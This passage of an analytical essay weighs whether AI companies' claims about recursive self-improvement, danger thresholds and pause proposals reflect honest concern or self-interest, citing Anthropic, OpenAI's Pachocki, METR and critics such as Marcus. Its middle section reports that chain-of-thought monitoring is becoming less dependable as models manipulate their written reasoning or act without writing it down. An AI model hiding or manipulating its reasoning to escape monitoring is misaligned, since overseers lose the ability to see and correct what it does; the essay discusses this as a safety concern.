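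That fits much of the record. Anthropic's people made stronger claims than outsiders did about code, and weaker ones about danger. Amodei said that his 90% forecast about code had come true within Anthropic, while Greenblatt, who works elsewhere, thought it hadn't. In August Anthropic judged that it was below its own threshold for AI research, while METR thought Anthropic might have crossed it. OpenAI was quick to announce its research intern, but earlier in the year it had judged that its coding model fell short of the "High" level.

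An honest company could produce the same pattern, though, because the thresholds are much harder to meet than the coding milestones. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met its threshold also seems to go against its interests. But the announcement is weaker evidence of honesty than it would have been in August, because METR had published its disagreement by November, and a company that leaves a known risk out of a share prospectus exposes itself to lawsuits.

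Yudkowsky set a very high bar for an intelligence explosion in 2008, when no AI company had a coding product to defend. He is a counterexample to the idea that writers set a high bar because they have a stake in a lab. If that were the reason, writers without a stake would set a lower one.

Comparing employees with outsiders has other problems. Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. People also choose where they work. Someone who thinks a careful company can manage the danger is more likely to join one, and might have set the same bar for alarm anywhere else. Almost every outsider also has something at stake. METR needs the companies' permission to study their internal data, Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to defend, and prominent critics of AI have past statements to protect.

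### Alarm that grew while the bar rose

People at the two leading companies came to sound more worried, though they should have become calmer if they had raised the bar mainly to avoid worrying. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought it more likely than not that an AI would be able to build a better version of itself on its own by the end of 2028. On 4 June Clark and a colleague, Marina Favaro, argued in Anthropic's post on self-improvement that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI.

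The post says a pause would require several leading labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. That is harder than monitoring missiles, because a training run is far easier to hide than a silo. The labs would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Such a trigger would be a bar for alarm that commits the labs to act, and Anthropic doesn't propose one.

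Anthropic's post asked for the option to slow down or pause, and said the company would expect to use it if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Some readers made the post sound bolder. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), for example, describes it as a call for the major labs to slow down or pause. The promise does not commit the company to anything until its rivals agree, so it is only modest evidence of how worried the company is.

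Pachocki went further in September, saying that, based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expects that AI could keep improving at its current speed until it reaches recursive self-improvement. He also thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

One of his reasons is technical. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish what the model writes there, so that training gives it no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own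 reasoning and can do more without writing any reasoning down.

Pachocki thinks recursive self-improvement is still to come, but he wants slowdowns before it arrives. His bar for saying that it has happened is therefore much higher than his bar for being alarmed, and a person can raise the first bar without becoming less worried.

He has his own conflict of interest. OpenAI is directing its research towards self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company also published its progress report alongside his essay. According to Fortune (2026), experiments per researcher hour reached their highest level in mid-August, the highest since OpenAI began tracking the figure in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers who were stuck, because agents now handle much of that work.

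A company's warning that its product may soon become too powerful also works as advertising, but a company that only wanted to advertise would hardly mention that it is losing one of its main ways of checking what the product is doing. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, an outside commentary, calls the lack of monitorability in OpenAI's Astra models alarming.

### The same figures as hype

In June, other people saw Anthropic's coding figures as marketing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who thought the figures showed that AI was helpful but not that it had made "a great leap". He also doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all jumping on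 a "hype train". Days earlier, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, and a recent funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion.

The timing is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Four weeks before the post, Axios reported that Anthropic was committing to publish details of how AI had sped up its work, along with its ideas about self-improvement. Anthropic had therefore planned to write about the subject before the week of the post, but it may already have been preparing to sell shares when Axios reported this, so the share sale could still have been a motive. Anthropic also warned that its most striking number overstates the gain, which companies with shares to sell don't usually do.

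The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, makes a more substantial argument in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement has been achieved if the term just means that AI is a useful coding tool. He worries instead about artificial general intelligence, which he defines as a machine that can autonomously do anything a human can. He thinks building one will take new ideas, and that a faster coding tool "will probably not end the world".

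Marcus therefore also places the danger beyond AI-assisted coding. His bar is higher than full automation of AI research, since an AI could do all of that research and still lack some human abilities. Pachocki disagrees, arguing that an AI can be very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Marcus doesn't explain in the post why an AI would have to match every human ability to be dangerous.

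He also calls Anthropic's post a bait and switch, because it warns of losing control but offers evidence only of faster coding under human direction. That is partly unfair, because Anthropic says plainly that it hasn't reached full self-improvement and that Claude still has large gaps in choosing goals. Its evidence also goes beyond coding to include the project in which Claude agents designed their own experiments.

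Marcus credits recent progress to the conventional software that companies have built around their neural networks, and says that pure deep learning "has largely hit a wall". Pachocki reports that improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, are making models much smarter even without writing out any reasoning. One test would be to give a model from 2024 the software tools of 2026. If Marcus is right, the older model should gain most of the abilities of a current one.

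The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) disputes a later step in the argument, that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. The group has published research disputing this step. Its objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's figures and would apply just as much if AI took over all of the company's research.

Marcus and Anthropic agree that AI writing code under human direction isn't the dangerous kind of self-improvement. Because Marcus, a leading sceptic, accepts this distinction, it looks less like an excuse when a worried writer draws it. Marcus and Anthropic disagree about whether the coding figures are an early sign of something bigger. Giansiracusa's forecast was "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't", which no result could contradict. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic sped up.
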